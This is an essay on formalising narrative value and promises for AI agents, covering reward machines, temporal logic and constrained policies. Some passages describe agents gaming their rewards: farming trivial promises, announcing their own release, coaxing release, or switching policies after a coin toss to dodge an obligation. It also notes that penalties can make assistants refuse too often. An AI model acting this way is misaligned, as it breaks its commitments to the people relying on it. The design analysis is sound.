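Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001), in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, asked people to rate descriptions of whole lives. Participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. The researchers named this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. Participants also rated a terrible life as better when some moderately bad years were added at the end. The researchers named this effect after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Russian writer who survived the Soviet labour camps.

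If people judged a life by summing its pleasure and pain, they would show neither effect, since the extra years add pleasure in the first case and pain in the second. Averaging would produce both effects, because mildly pleasant years lower the average of a wonderful life and moderately bad years raise the average of a terrible one. But if people only averaged, the position of the extra years wouldn't matter, and the effects were weaker when those years came in the middle of the life. So endings seem to get extra weight in these judgements. The judgements don't show whether anyone would choose the shorter wonderful life for themselves.

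In *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, Rozin and Stellar (2009) had people rate lives whose descriptions included events after the person's death. These events shifted the ratings, much as traditional endings do. An event after death can't change how much pleasure the life contained, so the raters must have been responding to something else, perhaps to what the life had led to. Rozin and Stellar note that most earlier work had varied how pleasant the ending was but not its meaning.

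### When a later event changes what an earlier one meant

The philosopher David Velleman argues that the order of events in a life matters because it affects what they mean. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), he compares two lives with equal total well-being. One begins in deprivation and rises to success and a peaceful retirement, while the other begins with a blissful childhood and declines into misery. He thinks most people would call the first life better. If they could be right, the value of a life is not the sum of how well off the person is at each moment.

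He supports this with an observation about biographies. When a biography opens with fifteen unhappy years, no reader thinks of the subject as already fifteen years "in the hole", though on the additive view those years would permanently lower the best total the life could reach. How much the bad years will count depends on what comes of them.

So far the argument would be compatible with a formula like Loewenstein and Prelec's, but Velleman's next step isn't. A politician spends years struggling in obscurity. In one version the politician finally wins an election, and in another the politician wins the lottery and retires young. Both versions can be equally pleasant at every moment, so that they improve equally and end equally well. Velleman still thinks their value differs, because the struggle earned the election victory, while the lottery win makes the struggle superfluous.

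Velleman makes the same point about misfortune. Someone who suffers a tragedy may learn from it, or may learn something equally valuable from an encyclopedia. If only the sum of well-being mattered, the source of the lesson would be irrelevant. But people care about learning from the tragedy in particular because, Velleman argues, doing so changes its place in the life: "An edifying misfortune is not just offset but redeemed". Similarly, ten years of marital strife may end in divorce and a happy second marriage, or may lead to happiness with the same partner. Daily well-being can be identical in both lives, but in the second the bad years become the foundation of the good ones.

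The National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010) uses arguments of this kind to define two events as narratively related if the later one can plausibly be seen as affecting the meaning of the earlier one. Affecting its meaning means limiting how we can truthfully evaluate the earlier event and which emotions are appropriate to it.

Of the preferences in this literature, only the preference for endings that earlier events prepare should be called narrative coherence. It can conflict with the preferences for improvement and for happy endings. In a tragedy, things get worse and the ending is terrible, but that ending may be exactly what the earlier scenes prepared. An agent rewarded for improvement or for happy endings would ruin the tragedy.

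Velleman also explains why events in middle age seem to matter more than events in youth. He argues that by middle age a person is writing the climax of a particular story, and only a few continuations will suit what has already happened. On his view, the later events carry no extra weight of their own.

### Is the shape itself what matters?

In *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, Dorsey (2015) distinguishes several possible reasons for preferring a life that improves over time. A decline may cause further unhappiness, or people may simply want their lives to improve. Later goods may count for more, or gaining may be good in itself and losing bad in itself. An improving life may also be a sign of valuable connections between events, such as a long project that finally succeeds. Dorsey favours this last explanation, which he takes from Velleman. His main argument against treating the shape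 as valuable in itself uses the example of a hangover.

Dorsey compares two weekends. In the "lost weekend", someone has a great time watching football on Friday, feels awful on Saturday and recovers slightly on Sunday. In the "found weekend", he starts with a hangover, gradually feels better and has the great time on Sunday. Dorsey sees very little difference in how good the two weekends are, even though the found weekend gets better over time and the lost weekend gets worse. If upward slopes were good in themselves, or later goods counted for more, the found weekend should clearly be better.

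The museum visitors seem to disagree, since 90% of them wanted to see the aunt before the friends. But their choice may have had to do with dread. Seeing the aunt first means spending the following week looking forward to the friends, which makes the moments more pleasant. Loewenstein and Prelec list savouring and dread among the likely causes of the preference for improvement. Unlike the surveys, Dorsey's comparison keeps the moments the same and changes only their order. His example won't settle the matter for everyone, since at least one philosopher, Joshua Glasgow, accepts that the found weekend is better.

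### Putting the connection into the later moment

An additive theorist can reply to Velleman by describing the moments more fully. Suppose two lives each contain a misfortune worth −10 and a lesson worth 4, but the lesson comes from the misfortune in the first life and from an encyclopedia in the second. Both lives add up to −6. If the first life is really worth 0, the theorist can value the day of its lesson at 10 instead of 4, because that is also the day the misfortune stopped being a waste. The sums are then 0 and −6, which match the values of the two lives.

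Velleman would not accept this as an account of well-being, because he argues that how well off someone is on a given day depends on the facts of that day. When the hopes of a hard youth come true later, we say that adulthood made up for the youth, not that the youth was less bad. On this view, two people who spend an afternoon learning equally useful things in equal comfort are equally well off that afternoon, whatever happened to them years before. Dorsey accepts that connections between events matter, but argues that this need not conflict with adding up the value of different times.

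The additive reply is good enough for designing a reward. The history-based reward already works this way, since the reward at one step doesn't have to measure how well off anyone is at that step. But on the day of the lesson, the state must include both the misfortune and what the lesson is about, and the designer needs a way to judge whether the lesson redeems the misfortune.

Velleman's argument still applies to that judgement. He claims that no algorithm can compute the value of a life from amounts of momentary well-being, even given their order. This rules out Loewenstein and Prelec's formula and the peak-end rule as measures of narrative value, along with anything else based only on well-being over time. The objection does not apply to functions that take the events themselves as input, such as software that scores whole stories or a model trained on human judgements of complete texts.

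Velleman also suggests that there may be turns of plot that no amount of happiness before or after can make up for. A numerical score can reflect this by capping how much pleasant moments can add. Without a cap, enough pleasant scenes will outweigh any absurdity in the plot in a weighted sum of pleasantness and coherence.

### People who don't live by a story

In *Against Narrativity* (2004), the philosopher Galen Strawson denies both that everyone experiences life as a story and that everyone should. He describes himself as Episodic, his term for people who have little sense that the self they are now was there in the remote past or will be there in the distant future.

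Velleman's defenders can answer that the value lies in how the events are connected and doesn't depend on anyone telling the story. Dorsey makes a similar point with an invented character who goes from prison to a celebrated career as a basketball coach. She wants to get out of prison, to coach well and to make up for her mistakes, but she never wishes for her life to have an upward direction. Dorsey thinks her turnaround still counts in favour of her life.

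This answers the claim that many people don't think in stories. It is less convincing against someone who, after thinking about it, values only the lesson in a redeemed misfortune. An assistant trained to steer that person's life towards a satisfying arc would be following somebody else's preferences. The objection applies less to promises, because an Episodic person who feels little connection with the self that promised on Wednesday still owes the friend help on Saturday. Readers who agree with Strawson about their own lives can also still expect the locked drawer in a novel to matter.

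## Writing a promise as a reward machine or a temporal-logic formula

A promise is much easier to write down than a well-shaped life, because it has only a few parts and nearly every promise has the same ones. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several independent programs deal with one another, use a standard notation for them. They speak of a commitment and write it as

$$C(\text{debtor},\ \text{creditor},\ \text{antecedent},\ \text{consequent})$$

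In Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019), a debtor promises a creditor to bring about a consequent if the creditor or another agent first brings about an antecedent. If an agent tells its friend, "Get a van and I'll help you move on Saturday," the agent is the debtor, the friend is the creditor, getting the van is the antecedent, and helping on Saturday is the consequent. There is no separate field for the deadline, so it goes into the consequent.

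Singh writes in *Commitments for MAS* that "commitment" in AI used to mean a single agent's attachment to a belief or a plan, with no second party. Telang and colleagues distinguish a goal, which is something the agent favours, from a commitment, which concerns what the agent ought to do for somebody else. An agent that promised to help someone on Saturday still owes the help, even if it would rather stay in bed.

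*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* describes how a commitment begins and ends. At first it is conditional. Once the friend has the van, it becomes detached, meaning the agent now owes the help outright. The commitment is satisfied if the agent helps and violated if it doesn't. If the friend never gets a van, the commitment expires without being violated. The friend can also release the agent. The agent can cancel too, but cancelling a detached commitment violates it.

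Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, includes delegation among the operations. The agent may hand the job to a neighbour, but it remains ultimately responsible, so it has broken its word if the neighbour doesn't do it. *An Ontology for Commitments in Multiagent Systems* adds that a condition counts as met when it holds in the world, whatever any agent believes. So the agent still owes the help if the friend forgets the promise, and it has not kept its word if it wrongly believes it has helped.

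### From a sentence to a formula

Engineers first used linear temporal logic (LTL) to check that computer systems behave as intended. The basic symbols of the language are propositions, each true or false at every step, such as *promised* (the agent makes the promise at this step). It combines them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and four operators for time:

- X φ: φ is true at the next step.
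- G φ: φ is true now and at every later step.
- F φ: φ is true now or at some later step.
- ψ U φ: ψ stays true until φ becomes true, which must happen eventually.

A first attempt at the promise is "always, if promised, then eventually delivered or released":

$$G\,\big(\textit{promised} \rightarrow F\,(\textit{delivered} \lor \textit{released})\big)$$

Suppose the agent promised on Wednesday to help and three years later still hasn't. The formula is not yet false, because the agent could still help later. Only an infinite trajectory without help or release makes the formula false, so the agent would never receive a penalty for violating it.

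A deadline solves this. Let F≤ₖ φ mean that φ becomes true within *k* steps, which is short for φ ∨ Xφ ∨ XXφ and so on, up to *k* X's. The promise becomes

$$G\,\big(\textit{promised} \rightarrow F_{\le k}\,(\textit{delivered} \lor \textit{released})\big)$$

If *k* steps go by after a promise with neither help nor release, the formula is false whatever happens next. The formula is long when written out in full. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses a relative of LTL that attaches time intervals to the operators, so that "within 30 days" takes a single symbol.

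The formula still has two loopholes. If the agent promises help with two different moves, one Saturday of carrying boxes can satisfy both promises, because the formula has only one proposition for delivery. A designer who wants two Saturdays of help needs separate propositions for each promise. The formula also doesn't specify who can release the agent from a promise. If *released* becomes true whenever anyone announces a release, the agent can free itself by announcing one.

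Bacchus and colleagues turned the logic round in 1996, so that formulas refer to the past instead of the future. They reasoned that an agent should earn rewards for what has actually happened. Their operators include "previously" and "since", and the designer attaches a number to each formula. The agent receives that number at every step where the formula is true. To reward only the first delivery after a promise, the designer writes

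$$\textit{delivered} \,\land\, \text{previously}\,(\neg\textit{delivered}\ \text{since}\ \textit{promised})$$

Combining several formulas, each with its own reward, can make early delivery score higher than late delivery. If the agent earns *r*₁ for delivering one step after the promise, *r*₂ for delivering within two steps and *r*₃ for delivering within three, it receives *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ for delivering after one step, *r*₂ + *r*₃ after two and only *r*₃ after three.

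Bacchus and colleagues also automated the choice of what to remember. For each formula, their algorithm works out what must have been true one step ago for the formula to be true now. "Not delivered since promised" is true now if the agent has just promised, or if it was true one step ago and the agent has not just delivered. So the algorithm adds one bit to the state. This is the same flag that fixed the moving-house example, but here the algorithm derives it from the formula.

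### A machine with four states

Bacchus and colleagues planned in worlds whose probabilities they knew. In 2018, a group in Toronto extended the idea to agents that must learn about the world by trial and error, and let the designer draw the memory as a small diagram. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues give a fuller account in *Reward Machines* (2020), which a journal published in 2022. They point out that somebody has to program the reward anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent.

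A reward machine has a finite set of states *U*, including a starting state. At each step, a labelling function *L* turns what just happened into a set of events, such as "the agent promised". A transition rule δᵤ determines the machine's next state from its current state and these events. A second rule, δᵣ, assigns each machine state its own reward function for the step. Klassen and colleagues draw a machine for the dinner example that gives a reward of 1 only if dessert comes after the main course.

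A machine for the promise needs four states at most:

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing owed | The agent promises | Owed | 0 |
| Owed | The agent helps | Kept | 0 |
| Owed | The friend releases the agent | Nothing owed | 0 |
| Owed | The deadline passes without help or release | Broken | −5 |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged. Helping also costs an effort of 1 in every state. Here are two trajectories that differ only on Saturday:

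| Day | First trajectory | Second trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | Promises: owed, 0 | Promises: owed, 0 |
| Thursday | Waits: owed, 0 | Waits: owed, 0 |
| Friday | Waits: owed, 0 | Waits: owed, 0 |
| Saturday | Helps: kept, −1 | Rests: broken, −5 |
| Return | −1 | −5 |

If the friend finds professional movers on Friday and releases the agent from the promise, the machine returns to the "nothing owed" state, and the agent isn't penalized for resting on Saturday.

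The machine gives the same returns as the version with a flag, and is the same flag with more labels. If a new promise led from "kept" and "broken" back to "owed", the machine would behave the same from those two states as from "nothing owed", and one bit would be enough. The extra states are useful when the past should matter in other ways, for example if an agent that has broken its word owes an apology.

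The reward is not Markov in the world state *s* alone, since resting on Saturday may bring 0 or −5. It is Markov in the pair ⟨*s*, *u*⟩, where *u* is the machine's state:

$$r'\big(\langle s,u\rangle, a, \langle s',u'\rangle\big) = \delta_r(u)(s,a,s'), \qquad u' = \delta_u\big(u, L(s,a,s')\big)$$

The current pair and the action determine the probabilities of the next pair, and together with the next world state they determine the reward. Any method that works for ordinary per-step rewards therefore works here, provided the policy takes both *s* and *u* as input.

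Reward machines have a fixed amount of memory, so they cannot count without limit. No reward machine can represent the promise "I'll buy you as many coffees as you have bought me" unless the designer sets a maximum number of coffees. A promise with a deadline of *k* steps needs *k* versions of the "owed" state, one for each number of steps remaining, unless the calendar is part of the world state.

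### Learning from promises the agent never made

An agent can learn by treating ⟨*s*, *u*⟩ as its state, but Toro Icarte and colleagues show that it learns faster if it also uses the machine's diagram. After each real step, their method, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), computes what the reward and next machine state would have been from every other machine state. The agent learns from these imagined experiences as well as the real one.

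Suppose an agent that has promised nothing rests on Saturday and gets a reward of 0. It can also work through the diagram from "owed", where the same rest would have led to "broken" and a reward of −5. This way, it learns the penalty for breaking a promise before it has made one. If the agent keeps a separate value for each pair of state and action, and never stops trying every pair, its policy converges to the best one.

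In one experiment, a simulated robot had to run back and forth between two points, with a reward of 1,000 for each lap. With CRM, it averaged nine laps in 1,000 steps by the end of training. The same learning algorithm without CRM did no better than random behaviour, even after 30 million steps. A third method, which learned each leg of the run as a separate task, averaged about six laps because the robot sprinted to each point without slowing down for the turn and overshot. An agent that learned "keep this promise" as a separate task might also do it in the quickest way, even if that disrupted its other plans.

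The imagined experiences are correct only if the world would have responded the same way had the machine been in the other state. Boxes and vans behave the same whether or not anyone made a promise, but a friend might storm off after a broken promise and not mind if nobody had promised anything. In that case, the imagined experiences are wrong unless the world state records what the friend remembers.

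### What to reward

The machine above only penalizes breaches, so the agent learns never to promise, as it does with the flag when there is no bonus. Similarly, penalties for bad answers can teach an AI assistant to refuse too often.

The obvious correction is to give a reward of, say, 2 for moving from "owed" to "kept". Promising to help and then helping now earns a net 1. But the machine doesn't account for what a promise is worth to anyone. An agent also gets 2 for promising to say good morning and then saying it, which takes perhaps 0.01 of effort. If the machine then lets it promise again, a hundred such promises earn a net 199, while a Saturday of carrying boxes earns 1. The running robot's reward had the same kind of loop, but its designers wanted as many laps as possible.

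Moving the reward to the moment of promising doesn't help, because a trivial promise then earns as much as a serious one. The size of the reward has to depend on how much the promise benefits the creditor. The friend benefits on Wednesday by not having to look for movers, and on Saturday by having the boxes carried, while a promise to say good morning benefits nobody. Basing the reward on these benefits, and giving it only for promises the friend has asked for or accepted, removes most of the incentive to make empty promises. It also requires an estimate of the benefits, which the diagram doesn't provide.

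The possibility of release also gives the agent an incentive to talk the friend into letting it off, because helping reduces its reward by 1 and release doesn't reduce it at all. Penalizing every release would lower the agent's reward even when the friend changes plans for their own reasons.

### A breach a hundred steps away

Suppose the agent has promised to have a parking permit ready for the van in 100 steps. Applying for it costs 0.1, the application has to go in today, and the promise costs nothing else to keep. The penalty for a breach is 5 and the discount factor is 0.95. Today that penalty is worth

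$$5 \times 0.95^{100} \approx 0.03$$

which is less than 0.1, so the agent doesn't apply. It would apply only if the deadline were at most 76 steps away. On Saturday it pays the full penalty, and by its own objective it has made no mistake.

A larger penalty helps only up to a point. The penalty has to be about 17 for a promise of 100 steps and about 2,850 for one of 200 steps. The designer could let the penalty grow with the length of the promise, so that its discounted value at the moment of promising is always 5. For a promise of 100 steps, the penalty at the deadline is then about 845. One step before the deadline, an agent that could still keep its promise would accept any other harm that reduced its reward by less than about 800 in order to keep it.

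Engineers often deal with distant rewards by shaping, which means adding small rewards for progress along the way. Toro Icarte and colleagues can compute these rewards automatically from the reward machine. But their form of shaping never changes which policies are best. The best policy here is to skip the application, so their shaping would only help the agent find that policy sooner.

Two other remedies do work. The designer can give the application its own deadline and penalty, which requires knowing in advance what preparation the promise needs. Or the designer can discount less. At a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is worth 1.83 today, so the agent applies, and with no discounting the penalty keeps its full value however far away it is.

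### Learning without a discount

An LTL objective has no discount. The agent tries to make the formula true with the highest possible probability. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) shows how this limits learning. Under a standard guarantee, an algorithm must, for any margin ε and any risk δ, find a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of practice steps it needs may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. The paper proves (Theorem 1) that an algorithm with this guarantee exists for a formula if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to settle whether the formula is true.

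An example based on their proof shows why. The agent has promised to deliver a parcel, with no deadline, and can use either of two couriers. On most days the parcel comes back to the depot, whichever courier takes it. With a small probability *p* per day, the good courier delivers it and the bad one loses it for ever. An agent that always uses the good courier delivers the parcel eventually, with probability 1. One that always uses the bad courier never does. Until the agent has seen a delivery or a loss, it can only guess which courier is which, so the number of practice steps *N* must satisfy

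$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

With δ = 0.1, that means about 1,600 steps if *p* is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if it is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know *p*, no number of steps is certain to be enough.

A deadline of 100 days removes the difficulty, because rare events that are hard to discover can no longer make much difference to the result. If *p* is one in a million, even the good courier has only about a 0.0001 chance of succeeding, so an agent that picks the wrong one loses almost nothing.

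But giving each promise a deadline is not enough to meet the theorem's condition. "Always deliver within *k* steps of promising" covers an endless series of promises, so a finite record can prove it false but never true. The whole objective has to end, as in "break no promise in the next 1,000 steps".

Agents can learn discounted rewards with this kind of guarantee because steps far in the future hardly count. The agent didn't apply for the permit for the same reason. When a promise has a known deadline, the sensible compromise is to give the project a fixed length and not discount its rewards. The theorem's positive result covers this case, and a breach at step 100 counts as much as one at step 1.

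Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on a problem like the couriers', with *p* between 0.1 and 0.001. The smaller *p* was, the more practice the algorithms needed before they reliably found a good policy. The theorem is about guarantees that hold in every environment, so it doesn't prevent an agent from learning in ordinary ones. An algorithm can also give a guarantee if someone tells it the smallest probability in the environment.

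In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) finds that earlier LTL methods with proofs of optimality are impractical because they need too much data and because it is unclear how to choose the settings on which the proofs depend. Shao's algorithm, which also learns from imagined experiences, is provably optimal and needs less data than existing methods.

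### Ten promises at once

If each of ten promises can be open, kept or broken, a single machine for all of them needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states. CRM would then learn from 59,049 experiences at every step. A more compact design runs ten small machines side by side. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues' method allows this, using a weighted sum of the machines' rewards and giving the policy a list of their states as input. The list has only ten entries, but a tabular method must still handle all 59,049 combinations.

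The policy needs to see the whole list of promises. Two promises for the same Saturday can conflict even if each is easy to keep alone, and an agent that doesn't know about the first has no reason not to make the second.

Designers can write a formula and let software translate it into a machine, but the machine may be enormous. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) note in *DeepDFA* that its size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case, though it is often quite small in practice. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues, however, say that translation typically produces large machines that are hard to interpret.

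The number of states the machine needs depends on whether one delivery can settle several promises. Suppose the agent can make one promise per step, each with a deadline of 30 steps. If one delivery settles every open promise, as in the loophole that let one Saturday count for two moves, the machine only has to track the age of the oldest one, which takes about 30 states. If each promise needs its own delivery, the machine has to track which of the last 30 steps left a promise open, which takes 2³⁰ states, or about a billion.

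### Recognizing a promise

So far the machine has received the event "the agent promises" as an input, but somebody has to write the labelling function that detects it. A robot's coordinates are enough to detect that it has reached the office, whereas whether "I'll see what I can do about Saturday" is a promise depends on tone, the relationship and what the friend had asked.

Recent work tries to spare designers from writing detectors by hand. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer logic, in which a proposition can be a statement such as "the robot is within a metre of the shelf, and the object's ID is H123, and it weighs less than 10". A general-purpose solver checks at each step whether the statement is true. In the full logic, no algorithm can tell for every formula whether it can be true, so the paper leaves out the operators that compare a quantity's value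 now with its value at the next step. The remaining formulas translate into reward machines.

The method combines CRM with a technique that treats the place where a failed attempt ended as if it had been the goal. It was tested on simulated parking and robot-arm tasks, and was the only one of four methods that learned to succeed on the hardest parking task.

This logic suits the terms of a promise, such as amounts, places and names. It suits the promise itself less well, because "for every *x*" can only range over things at a single moment, so a designer cannot write "for every *x*, if the agent promises *x*, it later delivers *x*". Instead, the state has to include a list of what the agent has promised, which the formula can then refer to.

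In *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads a task description in ordinary language, such as "Pick up the red box, then the green box, then the blue box", and produces both the events and the reward machine. In 114 of 120 runs, the machine was equivalent to one written by an expert. When the model received the expert's list of events, it succeeded in all 120. Writing the reward machine is therefore no longer the hard part for tasks with a clear order.

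A second model that can interpret images then does the labelling. Agents trained with these labels and expert-written reward machines put a cube in a drawer in 87% of attempts. Agents whose reward came from a model that judged the whole task at once succeeded in at most 6%. In a task that involved recognizing a closed drawer and window, labelling errors reduced the success rate from 97% with correct labels to 53% with the model's labels.

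A promise machine would be especially sensitive to such errors, because a single false report of delivery can move it to "kept" and release the agent from its obligation. If a detector makes this error at 2% of steps, independently each time, the chance of at least one false report in 100 steps is 87%.

Parac and colleagues reduce the damage by keeping a probability for each machine state instead of a single current state. In a grid world where they corrupted 2% of the labels, this raised the success rate from 55% to 79% on one task and from 70% to 85% on another. In the promise example, the penalty is 5 for resting if the agent promised to help, and 1 for helping whether or not it promised, so the agent should help whenever the probability that it promised is above 20%. It will sometimes help when it hadn't promised to, but it will seldom break a promise.

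Parac and colleagues report that their method works best when the events are easy to see in an image. Making a promise isn't easy to see in an image, but a language model reading the conversation might detect it fairly well.

Other researchers train the detector through the rewards. Umili and colleagues have the designer supply the machine, while a neural network learns which observations correspond to which events. For example, an agent that receives −5 on Saturday can infer that something it said earlier must have been a promise. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, train the machine and the detector together. In navigation tasks, their agents generally earned more reward than agents with an ordinary recurrent network, a neural network with an internal memory. However, Dewidar and Umili gave their system the true number of events.

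The advantage was largest in tasks with places to avoid. Dewidar and Umili attribute this to the immediate, unambiguous penalty for entering one. A broken promise gives a much weaker signal because the penalty arrives at the deadline, perhaps a hundred steps after the promise was made.

Learning a reward machine also requires the right rewards to be in place already. The agent can learn without help that a reward of −5 follows a broken promise, but only if a person or another program has recognized the breach and assigned the penalty. The method gives the agent a memory that fits the rewards, but the designer must still decide what counts as a promise and how large the penalty for a breach should be.

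## Treating a promise as a constraint on behaviour

So far, breaking a promise has carried a penalty, and the designer has had to choose its size. A group around Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh at the University of Michigan instead leaves the agent's reward unchanged and restricts the policies it may choose from. (This is not the Singh who wrote on commitments in the previous section.) On Saturday, helping still has a reward of -1 and resting a reward of 0, but an agent that has promised to help may not follow a policy of resting.

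### A target, a deadline and a probability

Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017), in *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*, define a probabilistic commitment as a triple ⟨Φ, *T*, *p*⟩, where Φ is a set of target states, *T* is a deadline and *p* is a probability. An agent that makes this commitment in state *s*₀ must follow a policy π for which

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(S_T \in \Phi \mid S_0 = s_0) \ge p$$

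Among the policies that satisfy this constraint, the agent may pick the one with the highest expected return. For the move, Φ could be the set of states where the friend's boxes are in the new flat, with *T* set to Saturday evening and *p* to 0.9. Only the state at the deadline matters, so the agent can finish early as long as the boxes are still in the new flat on Saturday evening.

The definition includes a probability because the van might not start. *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty* (Durfee and Singh, 2015) argues that an agent controls its actions but not their outcomes, so it can promise only to act in a way that makes the outcome likely enough. If it does, it has kept its commitment even if the boxes never arrive. *Semantics and algorithms for trustworthy commitment achievement under model uncertainty* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) compares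 this to surgery. A patient can't hold the surgeon to a successful outcome, but can expect a competent response to whatever the operation reveals. The promise machine of the previous section is stricter, because it moves to "broken" when the deadline passes without help or release, whatever the reason.

The agent still has to remember the promise, because the constraint applies on only one of the two Saturdays. The Michigan papers mostly avoid this issue by counting time from when the agent makes the commitment.

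### Finding the best policy that keeps the promise

If the agent knows how its environment works, it can find the best permitted policy by linear programming. The unknowns are numbers *x*(*s*, *a*), the expected number of times the policy takes action *a* in state *s*. The state includes the time, so no state can occur twice and each number is simply a probability. With *P* for the transition probabilities, the program is to maximize

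$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

subject to

$$x(s,a)\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{a'} x(s',a') = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a) + \mathbb{1}[s'=s_0],\qquad \sum_{s\in\Phi}\sum_a x(s,a) \ge p$$

The second condition requires the agent to leave each state *s*′ exactly as often as it arrives there, counting the start as one extra arrival. The first two conditions appear in any planning problem of this kind, and only the last one expresses the promise. In the solution, dividing *x*(*s*, *a*) by the total for state *s* gives the policy's probability of choosing *a* there.

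Suppose that helping succeeds with probability 0.9, because of the van, and that the agent has committed to *p* = 0.72. It must then help with probability at least 0.72/0.9 = 0.8. Since helping lowers the agent's reward by 1, the program's solution is to help with probability exactly 0.8, and the agent stays in bed one time in five. Zhang, Durfee and colleagues note in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making under Reward Uncertainty* that the best policy under a commitment may have to randomize in this way. Extra yes-or-no variables can force a definite choice in each state, but they make the program harder to solve.

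A designer who lowers *p* to allow for breakdowns may also let the agent skip some occasions when it could have turned up, because the agent has this slack whenever *p* is below 0.9, the highest feasible value. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2021), in *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments*, find this maximum by temporarily replacing the agent's reward with 1 for being in a target state at the deadline and 0 for everything else. The best expected return is then the highest probability that the agent can honestly promise.

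### Twin-States

An agent may also have to make a promise before it knows what keeping it will cost. In Twin-States, an example from the 2017 paper, the agent starts in state A and commits to being in A at the deadline with probability 1. It knows where each action leads but not all of the rewards:

| Action | Reward in A | Reward in B |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the other state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay, known option | 2 | 3 |
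| Stay, unknown option | 1, 3 or 5 | 0, 2 or 4 |

Trying the unknown option once in a state reveals its reward there. With 13 steps, a sensible plan is to try it in A, move to B, try it there, repeat whichever action has turned out best, and be back in A at the end. In the worst case, the unknown option gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The agent then earns 1 from the first try, nothing from the next two steps, 3 from each of nine steps in B and nothing from the move back, for a total of 28. An agent that knew the rewards would go straight to B, return to A at the end and earn 33, so the first agent's regret is 5. Without the promise, the informed agent would stay in B to the end and earn 36, so keeping the promise reduces its total reward by 3.

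Zhang and colleagues compared methods by their maximum regret, meaning the regret under whichever possible rewards are worst for the method:

| Method | 3 steps | 7 steps | 13 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize the worst regret of the next action only | 5 | 9 | 21 |
| Assume one set of rewards and plan for it | 3 | 13 | 31 |
| Plan for all the rewards, ignoring what it will learn | 3 | 10 | 22 |
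| Plan for what it may learn in the first three steps | 1 | 5 | 5 |

All four methods keep the promise, so the table shows only how much reward each gives up. The constraint leaves the agent plenty of freedom here, and the last method uses that freedom well.

### What the agent owes after bad luck

In another example from the same paper, an agent in state A commits to being in state D after two steps with probability at least 0.8. The first step takes it by chance to either B or C. From B it can reach D with certainty, but from C no plan reaches D with probability 0.8. If the agent lands in C, what does its commitment require?

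It can't owe 0.8 from where it stands, because that is impossible. If it owed nothing after any surprise, though, the promise would be nearly worthless. Durfee and Singh's answer is that the commitment binds the agent's policy from the moment it makes the promise. The 2020 paper turns this into a rule for replanning. At time *t*, the agent owes whatever probability its earlier policy π gave to reaching the target from its present state:

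$$p_t = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(S_T \in \Phi \mid S_t = s_t)$$

In the example, the original policy always goes from B to D and doesn't rely on C. An agent in C therefore has no obligation and can do whatever earns the most reward. An agent in B must go to D with certainty, which is more than the 0.8 it promised. If the agent reached B 80% of the time and then aimed for only a 0.8 chance of D, it would reach D only 64% of the time.

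This rule is more lenient than an ordinary promise. Suppose C means the van has broken down, and borrowing a car would give the agent a 50% chance of moving the boxes. If its policy never counted on the car, the rule lets it go home, but most friends would expect it to try. The agent would have to try if it had committed to the highest feasible probability of moving the boxes, which is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 with the car.

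The group's 2016 method had a looser rule, which let the agent switch to any policy that agreed with its actions so far and would have satisfied the commitment from the start. Zhang and colleagues later found that a dishonest agent could exploit this in some cases. For example, an agent that has promised to help with probability 0.5 might plan to toss a coin, help on heads and rest on tails. If the coin lands heads, the agent switches to a policy of resting on heads and helping on tails. The old rule allows this because the second policy, judged from the start, also helps half the time. If the coin lands tails, the agent keeps its first policy and rests, so it never helps. Under the new rule, once the coin has landed heads, the agent must help with certainty.

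### A better offer on Saturday

An agent can also fail to help because it finds a better option. Suppose it learns on Saturday morning that it could earn a reward *g* by doing something else. Helping gives a reward of −1, and the penalty for a breach is 5 as before. With the penalty, the agent breaks its promise when *g* − 5 > −1, that is, when *g* > 4. The alternative is a constraint with *p* = 1, assuming that help always succeeds.

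| Gain from the other offer | With a penalty of 5 | With a constraint of *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Helps | Helps |
| 3 | Helps | Helps |
| 10 | Breaks the promise | Helps |
| 1,000 | Breaks the promise | Helps |

Raising the penalty to 20 only moves the threshold to 19. If *p* is 0.95 instead of 1, the constrained agent will take the better offer 5% of the time, however large it is.

If the designer knows the most an agent could ever gain by breaking a promise, a penalty larger than that will make keeping the promise the best policy. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves a version of this, in which penalties above a certain size on trajectories that violate a constraint guarantee that the best policy satisfies it.

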